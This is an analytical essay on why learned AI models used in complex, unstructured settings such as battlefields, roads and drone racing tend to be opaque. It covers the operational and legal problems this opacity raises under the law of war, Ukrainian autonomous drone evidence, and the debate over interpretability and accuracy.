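# Opaque Learned Models in Complex, Changing and Unstructured Environments: Operational and Legal Problems

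## What is the problem, and what do its terms mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), opacity is the degree to which people cannot follow how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Developers train programs on data mostly where hand-written rules work badly, such as on busy roads, in disaster areas and on battlefields, and these programs are often opaque. A wrong output in such places can kill someone, and people must answer under the law for what their machines do.

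A small drone might search a shelled district for enemy fighters. Its software sorts what its camera and infrared sensor detect into people, vehicles, weapons and debris, and an operator some kilometres away checks the video before anything further happens. Manufacturers of loitering munitions (expendable aircraft that circle over an area and dive into a target) mostly advertise a similar arrangement. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), the manufacturers say that the operator must approve each strike over a two-way data link.

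Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, use a similar case to show what the operator adds. If the software flags an unarmed person as a threat, the operator can look at the footage, see no weapon, and prevent a strike. But if jamming has cut the link to the drone and it can attack without approval, nobody can stop the strike. Quite possibly nobody knew beforehand that the software could make this mistake, so nobody restricted the drone's use to avoid it. Such errors can arise in many ways in a damaged city. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that picks up several radiators close together, which the system then classifies as people. If that never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until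 after the attack.

### The claim in four steps

The general argument behind such cases comes from Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*. Both worked at the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, and they wrote about weapons, though much of the reasoning carries over to civilian vehicles. In outline:

1. People want AI most for tasks and environments that are complex, dynamic and unstructured.
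2. To perform well there, AI needs data-driven (learned) models, whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples or trial runs and not from rules a person wrote.
3. Learned models are opaque.
4. Opacity causes problems, both operational and legal.

A critic can reject any one of these claims and accept the rest. One critic might agree that hard conditions call for learned models but argue that developers could build them in a form people can read, which is disputed. Another might accept that the models are opaque but deny that this does much harm, as long as the weapon behaves as expected. Kwik and Van Engers also qualify their claims by calling the use of machine learning highly likely, possibly in combination with rule-based methods, and by directing their legal conclusion at AI that remains fully opaque.

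*AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces unpredictable and possibly unlawful outcomes to poor, scarce or biased data, and adds the "black box" nature of AI as a further point. A perfectly readable model trained on bad data would also make mistakes, but its readers would have a better chance of spotting them in time.

### What makes an environment hard

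"Complex" is a vague word, and Kwik and Van Engers give it content with a set of dimensions from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook:

- **Observable or not:** whether the sensors give access to everything in the surroundings that matters for the task.
- **Deterministic or not:** whether an action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
- **One agent or many:** whether others act there too. It also matters how many they are, whether they cooperate or compete, and whether new ones can arrive.
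- **Static or dynamic:** whether the surroundings can change while the system is still computing what to do.

Another dimension in their argument is structure, meaning reliable markings, fixed layouts or rules that a designer can build on. Civilian vehicles, for example, have road markings, signs and rights of way. Four settings show how the dimensions combine.

| Setting | Observable | Deterministic | Agents | Pace of change | Structure |
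|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory cell | Almost fully | Nearly | One robot; a fence keeps people out | Almost none | High: fixed layout, known parts |
| Open sea | Partly | No: wind and waves | Few | Mostly slow | Low: rights of way, no markings |
| Motorway | Partly: vehicles block the view | No | Many, mostly cooperative | Fast | High: lanes, signs, one direction of travel |
| Contested city | Poorly: walls, smoke, rubble | No | Many: allies, civilians, enemies | Fast | Low: damaged, often unmapped |

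The open sea has little structure, but machines can operate there fairly easily because there is so little to hit or to mistake for something else. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), this is why autonomy in targeting mostly began at sea and in the air, while ground vehicles have had mixed success. A motorway is crowded and fast, but its lanes and rules make the designer's job much easier. A contested city is also crowded but has no such lanes, and some of the people in it want the machine to fail. They can jam it, disguise themselves or block the streets on its map.

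Difficulty depends on the task as well as the place. Kwik and Van Engers point out that flying over a dense city is not much harder than flying elsewhere, but telling apart the people and objects below is far harder. Difficulty also depends on where the system was trained. DSIAC's *A New Take on Modeling Simulation for Improved Autonomy*, from a US defence information centre, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast. The coast is simpler by most of the measures above, but the drone's sensors pick up very different data there, and a system trained on the city may perform poorly.

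### A written rule and a trained network

Reading handwritten digits is a simple task that shows how a learned model differs from a rule. Michael Nielsen's online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning starts from the obvious rule that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. To turn this rule into code, a programmer must decide whether the loop has to close, how far the stroke may lean, and how to handle a hurried 4 whose top has closed up. Each decision has exceptions, and those have further exceptions. The finished program may be clumsy, but when it misreads a digit, the programmer can find the line of code responsible.

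A neural network starts from labelled examples. Say each digit is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, so that the network receives 784 brightness values, x₁ to x₇₈₄. Each of 30 intermediate units multiplies every value by a weight of its own, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ. Its output is therefore

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b).

Ten final units, one for each digit, do the same with those 30 outputs, and the unit with the highest value gives the answer. At first the weights are random and the answers are worthless. A training program, which nobody has told to look for loops, then compares the answers with the correct labels for thousands of pictures and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

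This network is tiny by current standards, with 23,860 adjustable numbers. An engineer can print them all out, but there may be no single number that stands for "loop", and no line of code explains a particular mistake. Kwik and Van Engers observe that a model with only 17 variables is already impossible to picture, and that in a deep network, one with many layers of units, no single unit determines the output. Software that has to find a person behind a broken wall in bad light is larger still, typically with millions of adjustable numbers or more.

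Learned models are opaque more because of their size than because they are learned. Wood and Rebera leave some small trained models out of their account because people may be able to understand them. For example, a chart of five yes-or-no questions that a computer has fitted to data is a learned model, and anyone can read it.

### Kinds and degrees of opacity

People may also fail to understand a system for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 analysis Wood and Rebera follow, distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of the model itself. In the drone's case, the manufacturer might refuse to release the software, the operator might be unable to read code, and the engineers who built the drone might be unable to explain why it mistook radiators for people. Disclosure would remove the secrecy and a trained adviser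 could supply the missing expertise, but neither would help the engineers explain the mistake. The four-step claim is about the third source, the model's complexity.

That complexity comes in degrees. Kwik and Van Engers borrow a distinction between strong black boxes, which are completely opaque, and weak ones, where an analyst can at least roughly rank the variables by importance. They also assess whole systems rather than single models, because several models that are each understandable may combine into a system nobody can follow.

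Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice if a competent expert could trace its workings but it has too many connections to get through, or if developers retrain it every few weeks and reviewers cannot keep up. It is opaque in principle if no human can understand it at all, for instance because its layers correspond to nothing people can identify, or because the system rewrites its own program during a mission. They hold that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues instead that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, since people build them for a purpose and make choices in doing so. This seems right about purposes and choices, which the drone's developers could document in full, but it helps less in explaining why the model classified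 one patch of pixels as a person.

### Predictability and understandability

In ordinary speech, understanding a machine means nearly the same thing as knowing what it will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked a small sample of 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most brought up predictability unprompted. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, treats the two as separate requirements: a system should do what people expect, and do so for intelligible reasons.

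*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) defines understandability as depending on both the system and the person's capacity to understand it, so the same drone may be understandable to its engineer but baffling to its operator. It distinguishes technical predictability, which is whether the system performs as its testing or training data would suggest, from operational predictability, which is whether the people using it can anticipate what it will do. An old-fashioned pressure mine is technically predictable because it goes off reliably under enough weight, but it is operationally unpredictable because the soldiers who lay it cannot say who will step on it or when.

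Either quality can occur without the other:

- **Predictable and understood:** a robot arm that stops whenever its safety gate opens, because a programmer wrote that rule.
- **Predictable but not understood:** the digit network, reading clean forms from the same scanner every day. Its error rate holds steady although nobody can trace a single reading. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) draws a comparison with physics, where people predict the outcome of common processes without following particular atoms.
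- **Understood but not predictable:** a patrol drone that draws its route at random each night so that an enemy cannot learn it. The program may be ten lines long, and still nobody can say where the drone will be at midnight.
- **Neither:** a Humvee that Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, taught to steer in 1991 by having a computer record his own driving. As Scientific American tells it, everything seemed to go well until the vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved.

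The digit network complicates the four-step claim because it shows that an opaque system can still be predictable. Opacity prevents people from reasoning from a system's mechanism to its behaviour in a situation nobody has tried. They can still make predictions from tests and earlier use, but only for conditions like those already met. Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, states that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in environments consistent with their training. The digit network stays in its scanner, where conditions are familiar, but the Humvee met unfamiliar conditions when it came to a bridge. The trouble therefore comes more from opacity combined with a changing environment than from opacity alone. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, find that neither understandability nor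 predictability is static or universally measurable, and that users have more difficulty understanding and anticipating a system as it and its surroundings grow more complex.

The two deficits also cause problems for different people. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists them as separate problems. Unpredictability hinders verification because testers cannot try every condition. A lack of explanations makes commanders reluctant to trust a system's recommendations and makes failures harder for engineers to diagnose. Marijan reports Wood's earlier argument that a commander can do without explanations but needs to know when the system will function correctly and when it will not. She adds that investigators of a possible war crime need some explanation to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person was at fault.

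### The law of war in brief

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules on attacks matter most for opaque weapons.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.
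- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible beforehand to respect distinction and keep civilian harm to a minimum.

All three are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Kwik and Van Engers note that much of IHL binds every state as custom, regardless of which treaties it has joined. Whoever launches the drone must therefore judge, before the link fails, what it is likely to hit, although how much foresight the rules require is debatable.

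## Why are the hardest conditions the ones where learned models are used?

Speed, unreliable radio links and a shortage of people discourage armies from keeping a pilot in control of every drone until impact, even though doing so could avoid many legal problems.

### Why people want machines to act alone

When military writers discuss speed, they often start from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Whoever completes the loop faster can act before the opponent has finished reacting. Kwik and Van Engers note that software can save time by taking over a single stage. For instance, a program that sorts incoming aircraft by landing priority lets an air traffic controller work faster while still making every decision. People may be too slow at every stage to respond to an incoming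 missile, and automatic systems have intercepted projectiles for decades.

Delay also matters against slower targets. In Ukraine, pilots steer small first-person-view (FPV) drones into their targets using live video from the drone. The signal delay is two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A truck doing 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 metres during that delay.

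The link may also fail completely. Water, rock, hills and buildings block radio signals, and armies jam them. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so that a drone loses contact with its pilot on the final approach. *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, names such electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomous systems. American buyers also want autonomy. According to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026), the Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the startup Neros, whose winning model can fly itself to a target the operator has selected.

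Remote control can already keep soldiers farther from danger, which weakens the argument that autonomy is needed to protect them. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. But remote control needs pilots, and Russia outnumbers Ukraine about three to one in manpower, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Flying an FPV drone manually takes long practice, whereas CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

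Civilian developers have similar reasons. A rescue robot in a collapsed tunnel loses its radio link, just as a drone does. A car cannot wait for a remote driver to brake, and a taxi firm saves no wages if every car needs a remote driver. Kwik and Van Engers also report a humanitarian argument that machines would harm fewer civilians because they react faster and feel no fear or anger. Developers of driverless cars similarly argue that their cars would crash less often than human drivers.

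### The Ukrainian hit rates

The best-known evidence that autonomy helps is a rise in the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figure comes from the CSIS report, and Breaking Defense (2025) restated it as AI-assisted drones being three or four times as likely to hit. Bondar interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers, and several from different organisations agreed that the numbers were right, but she did not measure the rise in a trial.

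Some of these people sell the technology. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for $50 to $100, spoke to CSIS and later gave Kyiv Independent a similar estimate, a rise from 20% to 80%, based on early results from one brigade, so the two estimates may not be independent. The improvement is also smaller when compared with highly skilled pilots. CSIS puts their hit rate at 30–50%, against 10–15% for most cheap FPV missions, which makes the improvement over skilled pilots a factor of about 1.4 to 2.7. A "hit" also means landing within a reasonable radius, not striking the weak point of a tank. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this follows almost directly from the hit rates (at 12%, a hit takes about eight tries) and is probably not separate evidence.

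Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a more formal test in 2026. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven hit at least twice and passed. About six would be expected to pass if every drone had a 75% chance of hitting on each attempt, and three or four if the chance were 50%. The result fits the interview figures, but it rests on very few flights, and the published account includes neither jamming nor a comparison with human pilots. Autonomous guidance probably helps a lot, especially where links are bad and pilots inexperienced, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps in combat.

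The figures are weaker evidence for learned models than for autonomy. The Kyiv Independent reports that guidance on the final approach long relied on fairly simple machine vision, similar to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. Bondar herself told the paper that marketing drove much of the talk about AI.

### Demand that does not depend on AI, or on hard conditions

Connecting a drone to its pilot with a long optical fibre also avoids jamming, and it needs no AI. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Pilots also do not always need help once they have a clear picture. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that a fibre-optic drone scored 99.3 in the first round of the Pentagon's contest, against stationary targets and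 without jamming.

A cable adds weight, can snag and runs out. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes Ukrainian attacks on Russian supply convoys with drones that have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and use AI to home in on their targets. There are few alternatives to autonomous guidance at these distances. But Ukrainian forces mainly want software to guide the drones, and are much more reluctant to let it choose targets. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance of drones that cross Russian cities being allowed to do so soon. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or the drone's own side.

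Much useful AI is never used in such conditions. Warehouse robots carry goods over marked floors in areas closed to the public. CSIS reports that software for analysing sound and text, including intercepted messages, replaces 99% of the human labour involved, and an analyst can check its output before anyone acts on it. When Kwik and Van Engers wrote in 2021, armed forces also mostly confined their autonomous machines to controlled places. The Israeli Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, drove itself only along the Gaza border, which was well mapped and changed little.

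These cases show that an organisation can sometimes change the environment instead of the software, by mapping a route, fencing off a floor or laying a cable, although an army cannot do much of this in a city that its enemy holds. The cases do not refute the first step of the claim, which concerns where people most want AI.

Part of the military demand comes from rivalry. Kwik and Van Engers argue that if one side automates a task, the other has to follow or fall behind in Boyd's loop. The US Defense Department has justified its spending by the need to keep an edge over Russia and China. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines the Russian side of the competition. An agreement between rivals could in principle reduce this demand, but the robot in the tunnel would still need to act on its own because rock blocks the signal.

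### Why programmers run out of rules

Suppose, then, that the machine must act alone somewhere difficult. Kwik and Van Engers take from Russell and Norvig's textbook three reasons why its developers might turn to machine learning:

1. They cannot anticipate every situation the machine will meet.
2. They cannot anticipate every change, particularly when an opponent is trying to cause trouble.
3. They do not know how to write the task down as a program. People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how, and they teach others mostly by making them practise.

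The first reason is easiest to see in a single perception task. A pilot marks a truck on the screen, the link fails, and the program must keep track of the truck until impact. An obvious rule is to search each new video frame for the patch of pixels most like the one the pilot marked. On an open road at noon this may be enough. Then the exceptions start:

- The truck drives into shade and its pixels darken, so the programmer makes the program ignore brightness. Now a dark shed of the same shape matches too.
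- The truck goes behind some trees. The programmer adds a rule that it will come out at the same speed, but the driver may have stopped there.
- At a bend the camera loses sight of the truck's side and picks up its rear, which looks quite different. The program needs stored views from many angles, and each extra view is another chance to match the wrong object.
- The crew throws a net over the truck, or parks it beside two others of the same model.

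The exceptions also combine. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and twenty give more than a million. A programmer can handle many combinations with one well-chosen rule, but must first realise that they belong together.

To build a learned model, developers collect pictures of trucks in shade, behind branches and from all sides, and a training program finds what the pictures have in common. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his company's neural network can recognise a vehicle as it passes through shadows or along a treeline, where software that has locked on to a set of pixels loses it. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, but the explanation is plausible. The pictures may still lack some combination of conditions, and the developers have no list that would show them what is missing.

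The second reason is that engineers can update learned models faster after an unforeseen change. A network that stops learning once it is deployed has no special ability to cope with new camouflage, but engineers can add new pictures and retrain it without working out a new rule. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies continually retraining their models as Russian decoys and camouflage change. They use small models and small datasets, partly because the software has to run on cheap chips.

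Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a soldier who must judge whether an approaching civilian is a threat, a skill that nobody can put into words. They think designers who want to automate such judgments will probably use machine learning. That would not guarantee success. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from cheap Ukrainian cameras could tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian.

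### Learned and engineered controllers in a race

Drone racing allows a cleaner comparison than battlefield reports, because researchers can keep the track and the drone the same and change only the controller. Battlefield reports combine the effect of the software with the effects of the pilot, the weather and the target. In a race, the drone must fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as it can.

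Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers for a racing drone. Two used optimal control, in which engineers write equations for how the drone moves and a solver works out the best commands. One, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then tries to keep the drone to that timetable. The other, contouring control, follows a path without fixed times and adjusts its plan in flight. The third was a neural network that they trained by reinforcement learning. It tried commands in a simulator, and the training program adjusted it to collect more reward.

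All three used the same simplified model of the drone's physics. The researchers tested them in a simulator built on that model, in a more realistic simulator, and on a real drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
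| Realistic simulator | no lap time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no lap time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The engineered controllers were faster when they finished, where the equations described the physics fairly well. They failed more often as the equations became less accurate.

One might guess that reinforcement learning is simply better at finding solutions. Song and colleagues tested this by training a network to follow the timetable, and it did so less accurately than the conventional solver. They then trained networks by the same method on two different goals. In the realistic simulator, the network that aimed to keep to the timetable failed, while the one that aimed to make progress towards the next gate got through every gate. The reward for progress at time step k was

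r(k) = ‖g − p(k−1)‖ − ‖g − p(k)‖ − 0.01‖ω(k)‖,

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. The drone thus earned the distance it had gained on the gate, minus a small penalty for spinning. A crash cost 10 points and finishing earned 10.

This formula doesn't specify where the drone should be at a given moment. If a weak battery puts the drone behind schedule, a tracking controller will command more thrust to catch up, even though the motors may already be at full power. The network has no schedule to follow, so it steers the drone toward the gate from its current position. The researchers also varied thrust and drag at random during training, so the network was trained on drones that did not quite match the equations.

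The engineered methods do much better when speed matters less, as it may well for a delivery company. An earlier team limited the thrust and achieved a 100% success rate with trajectory tracking on a real drone, at 6.12 seconds a lap, about 14% slower than the network.

In June 2022 the learned controller also beat three champion pilots in Zurich, but with the help of external cameras that measured its position almost perfectly. The drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) flew without that help, using one camera and its own motion sensors. In April 2025 it won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi, raced over two laps of a track with 11 gates. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, while the recorded times for human pilots ranged from 19.14 to 24.07 seconds. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*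 reports that its controller needed millions of tries in simulation. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry in the championship, which used planned trajectories and reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial, compared with about 100 km/h for MonoRace. The teams differed in too many other ways for this to count as a test of the controllers.

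A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next contest in January 2026. He beat another team's autonomous drone by five races to four after the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover, according to *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers published by ITWeb. A researcher on the losing team told Khaleej Times' Arabic edition that Kim could carry on after a collision but their drone could not. She added that light the drone had not trained in could affect its camera, and that turbulence from another drone nearby could make it lose control.

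A racing hall is therefore hard in that the flight is very fast and exact equations can't describe the aerodynamics, but easy in that the gates stay put and the drone carries a map of them. Even MonoRace, a winner, could not detect other aircraft, and it flew into one in a race between four autonomous drones. *On Your Own* (2025), on another racing drone from Abu Dhabi, still lists safe races between people and robots as an open research question.

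Walking robots pose a similar problem, because it is hard to write equations for how a foot slips on gravel or sinks into mud. Song and colleagues cite four-legged robots on difficult terrain as another success for reinforcement learning. Training on many simulated surfaces has the same benefit as training with varied thrust. Progress with vehicles on rough ground has been slower in Ukraine, where CSIS found in 2025 that companies had hardly begun to add autonomous navigation to ground vehicles.

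### One network or several parts

MonoRace is only partly learned. One neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. A hand-written routine then finds the gate's edges and corners, and ordinary geometry gives the drone's position from the gate's known size. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges this position with readings from the motion sensors. A second, small network turns the result into motor commands 500 times a second.

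On tight turns, the forces exceeded the accelerometer's range, the false readings corrupted the filter's estimates, and two of four flights with one controller crashed. Bahnam and colleagues added an engineered rule that replaces such readings with values from a physical model of the drone, and the next three flights all succeeded. However, the design depends on rectangular gates. Its corner-finding routine would be useless on a round gate, which a human pilot can adapt to without training.

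Driverless cars raise the same design question on a larger scale. Developers traditionally used separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and steer. They first used neural networks for detection, because hand-written rules did worst there, and later for prediction and planning. An end-to-end model instead uses a single network to turn camera images into a path or steering commands. Pomerleau trained an early one to steer a Humvee in 1991, and Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to this approach in 2024.

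Training a driving network as a whole is attractive for a reason similar to the one Song and colleagues found in drone flight. A fixed interface between two modules discards information. If the detection module passes on only "pedestrian, 12 metres, left", the planner cannot take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. A network trained as a whole can use whatever in the image helps it drive. But engineers lose the intermediate results that they could read and test, so some train the modules together while keeping readable outputs between them, or put engineered safety limits around the network. Fully end-to-end training does not always improve performance either. Bahnam and colleagues note that end-to-end racing drones had not yet matched the best systems with separate parts, although they consider the approach promising.

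### Which tasks need learning

A single mission contains easy and hard tasks, so "hard conditions" is too coarse a category for deciding which method to use. VGI-9, a guidance system common in Ukraine, has a cruise control for jammed areas that follows a simple rule, holding the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the area. CSIS credits this feature with significantly improving the chances of success. The Lyutyi, a long-range attack drone, combines methods. Analysts plan its route in advance, drones of this kind find their position by comparing camera images with stored maps, and a person mostly handles the final approach.

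| Task | What it seems to need |
|---|---|
| Cross a jammed area | A hand-written rule |
| Find one's position from an object of known size | Geometry |
| Follow a marked vehicle over open ground | Simple image matching |
| Fly a known track at moderate speed | Engineered control |
| Fly the same track at the motors' limit | Learned control |
| Recognise a vehicle in shade, trees or camouflage | A learned model |
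| Tell a fighter from a civilian | Probably a learned model, if software can do it at all |

The second step of the claim therefore holds for only some of these tasks. Learning is hardest to avoid when a machine has to recognise things, or when its movements are too complicated for the available equations. An armed drone also relies on recognition to distinguish civilians from military objectives, so the task for which it most needs a learned model is also where mistakes matter most in law.

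## Must a model that copes with such conditions be opaque?

A machine that has to recognise vehicles under trees may need a learned model, but that does not mean the model must be opaque, since some small learned models are easy to read. The third step of the claim holds only if developers cannot build a similarly readable, or interpretable, model without losing the performance that led them to use learning.

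### How training produces opacity

A training program that fits a network to pictures of trucks adjusts the weights only to reduce the error, whether or not people can understand the result. The response to a wheel may be spread over hundreds of units, many of which also respond to windows or round stones, so an engineer learns little by examining one unit. The engineers chose the number of layers, the pictures and the measure of error, but not what the units respond to. Wood and Rebera add that people may be unable to tell which parts of the finished program follow from the designers' instructions and which from patterns in the data.

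Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns a trained model relies on, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how training produced it. Prediction opacity keeps engineers from saying why a drone classified radiators as people. Learning opacity keeps them from saying beforehand what else will change when they add pictures of radiators and retrain. Secrecy plays no part in it, since the engineers have the code, the data and every weight at every step. Stein and Raidl trace it to three properties of training:

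- **Sensitivity to starting conditions.** Engineers choose the range from which the computer draws the random starting weights. In one experiment, changing only this range altered the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned its task with one setting and failed to learn it at all with a slightly different one.
- **Feedback.** At each step, weight i changes from wᵢ to wᵢ − εgᵢ, where ε is a small constant and gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The slope depends on the current values of all the other weights. Moving one weight therefore changes the next step for the rest, which in turn changes the next step for that one. Researchers have no useful formula for where millions of such weights will end up, so they run the training and observe the result.
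- **Dependence on context,** which here means the training data. Researchers altered a single training picture so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the retrained model changed its answers on 16 of 30 test pictures. The order of the pictures can matter as well.

The statistician Breiman (2001) saw similar instability when he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. He also found it in decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions. Leaving out 2 or 3% of the data could produce a quite different tree that was about as accurate. Anyone could still read the resulting tree, even though nobody could have predicted it, so an unpredictable training process does not by itself make the finished model unreadable. Stein and Raidl suspect that some opacity in machine learning is irreducible,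 except in algorithms that are interpretable from the outset.

### The dispute over accuracy

Readable models may be less accurate. Breiman gave the classic statement of this trade-off, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He had once shown a decision tree about delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges, who saw at once which district was slow. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, each with some randomness in its choice of variables, and lets them vote. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Some of his error rates were:

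| Data | Input variables | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 pixels | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Her best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 factors that US courts have used to predict whether someone will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS, trained on data from Broward County in Florida, produced a list of just three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.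 False positives and false negatives were each about as frequent as with COMPAS.

This comparison is a weaker answer to the third step than it looks. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. It could be perfectly readable if published. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a better example from the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac, where a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. In Rudin's work on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The readable ones also let power engineers spot errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

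Rudin attributes such results to noise, meaning that the same inputs can have different outcomes. Two people may have identical records, and only one is arrested again. No model can predict such outcomes well, so many different models do about equally well, and a large enough group of good models probably includes a simple one. The argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple models can approximate complex ones.

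Breiman's figures fit this only roughly. The forest beat a single tree by 1.1 points on diabetes, which is hard to predict from eight variables, and by 10.9 points on digits, where a clear image shows which digit it is. But it also halved the error on breast cancer, with nine variables. Part of the forest's advantage may be due to his 1984 method for building single trees, which did not search for the best tree overall. Rudin reports that modern programs can find accurate small trees within minutes.

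### Images, radar and moving scenes

Rudin concedes that recognising objects in images is not a noisy problem in her sense, and that extremely complex networks dominate it. Battlefield images may be noisier than the photographs she has in mind, because a distant warm shape in an infrared picture could be a soldier or a farmer. Her second condition would still fail, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing on its own. If a truck moves a metre to the left, most of its pixels change, so a short list of rules about raw pixels cannot approximate a good recogniser.

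Whether readable rules can classify radar data depends largely on the stage of processing. Raw echoes are like pixels, in that a single value means little by itself. Once conventional signal processing has turned them into a track with a speed, height and heading, each value has a clear meaning, and a few rules may be enough to separate an airliner from a missile. In a moving scene, what matters is often how things change, such as whether a pedestrian is slowing down. Readable rules could use that too, but only after another program has found the pedestrian. End-to-end driving models skip this separate detection step, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) found that their predictions frequently follow learned correlations that need not make causal sense.

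Rudin's argument about tabular data therefore applies mostly to the steps after perception. She argues that developers can also build some interpretability into the perception network without losing accuracy, and two designs are meant to do this.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe the original design, ProtoPNet, which works as follows:

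1. An ordinary neural network turns the picture into a grid, in their tests 7 by 7, with a list of numbers for each cell.
2. The program compares each list with stored prototypes, which are lists taken from patches of training pictures. If d is the distance between two lists, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. This is large when the lists nearly match and close to zero when they are far apart.
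3. It keeps the best match for each prototype.
4. A weighted sum of these matches gives a score for each class.

The program can then display the patches it based its answer on, for example a wheel in the new picture beside a similar wheel from training. This could reveal some cases where a model relies on irrelevant features. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which showed the type of machine and nothing about the patient. If a prototype network did the same, it might display the printed word as its evidence.

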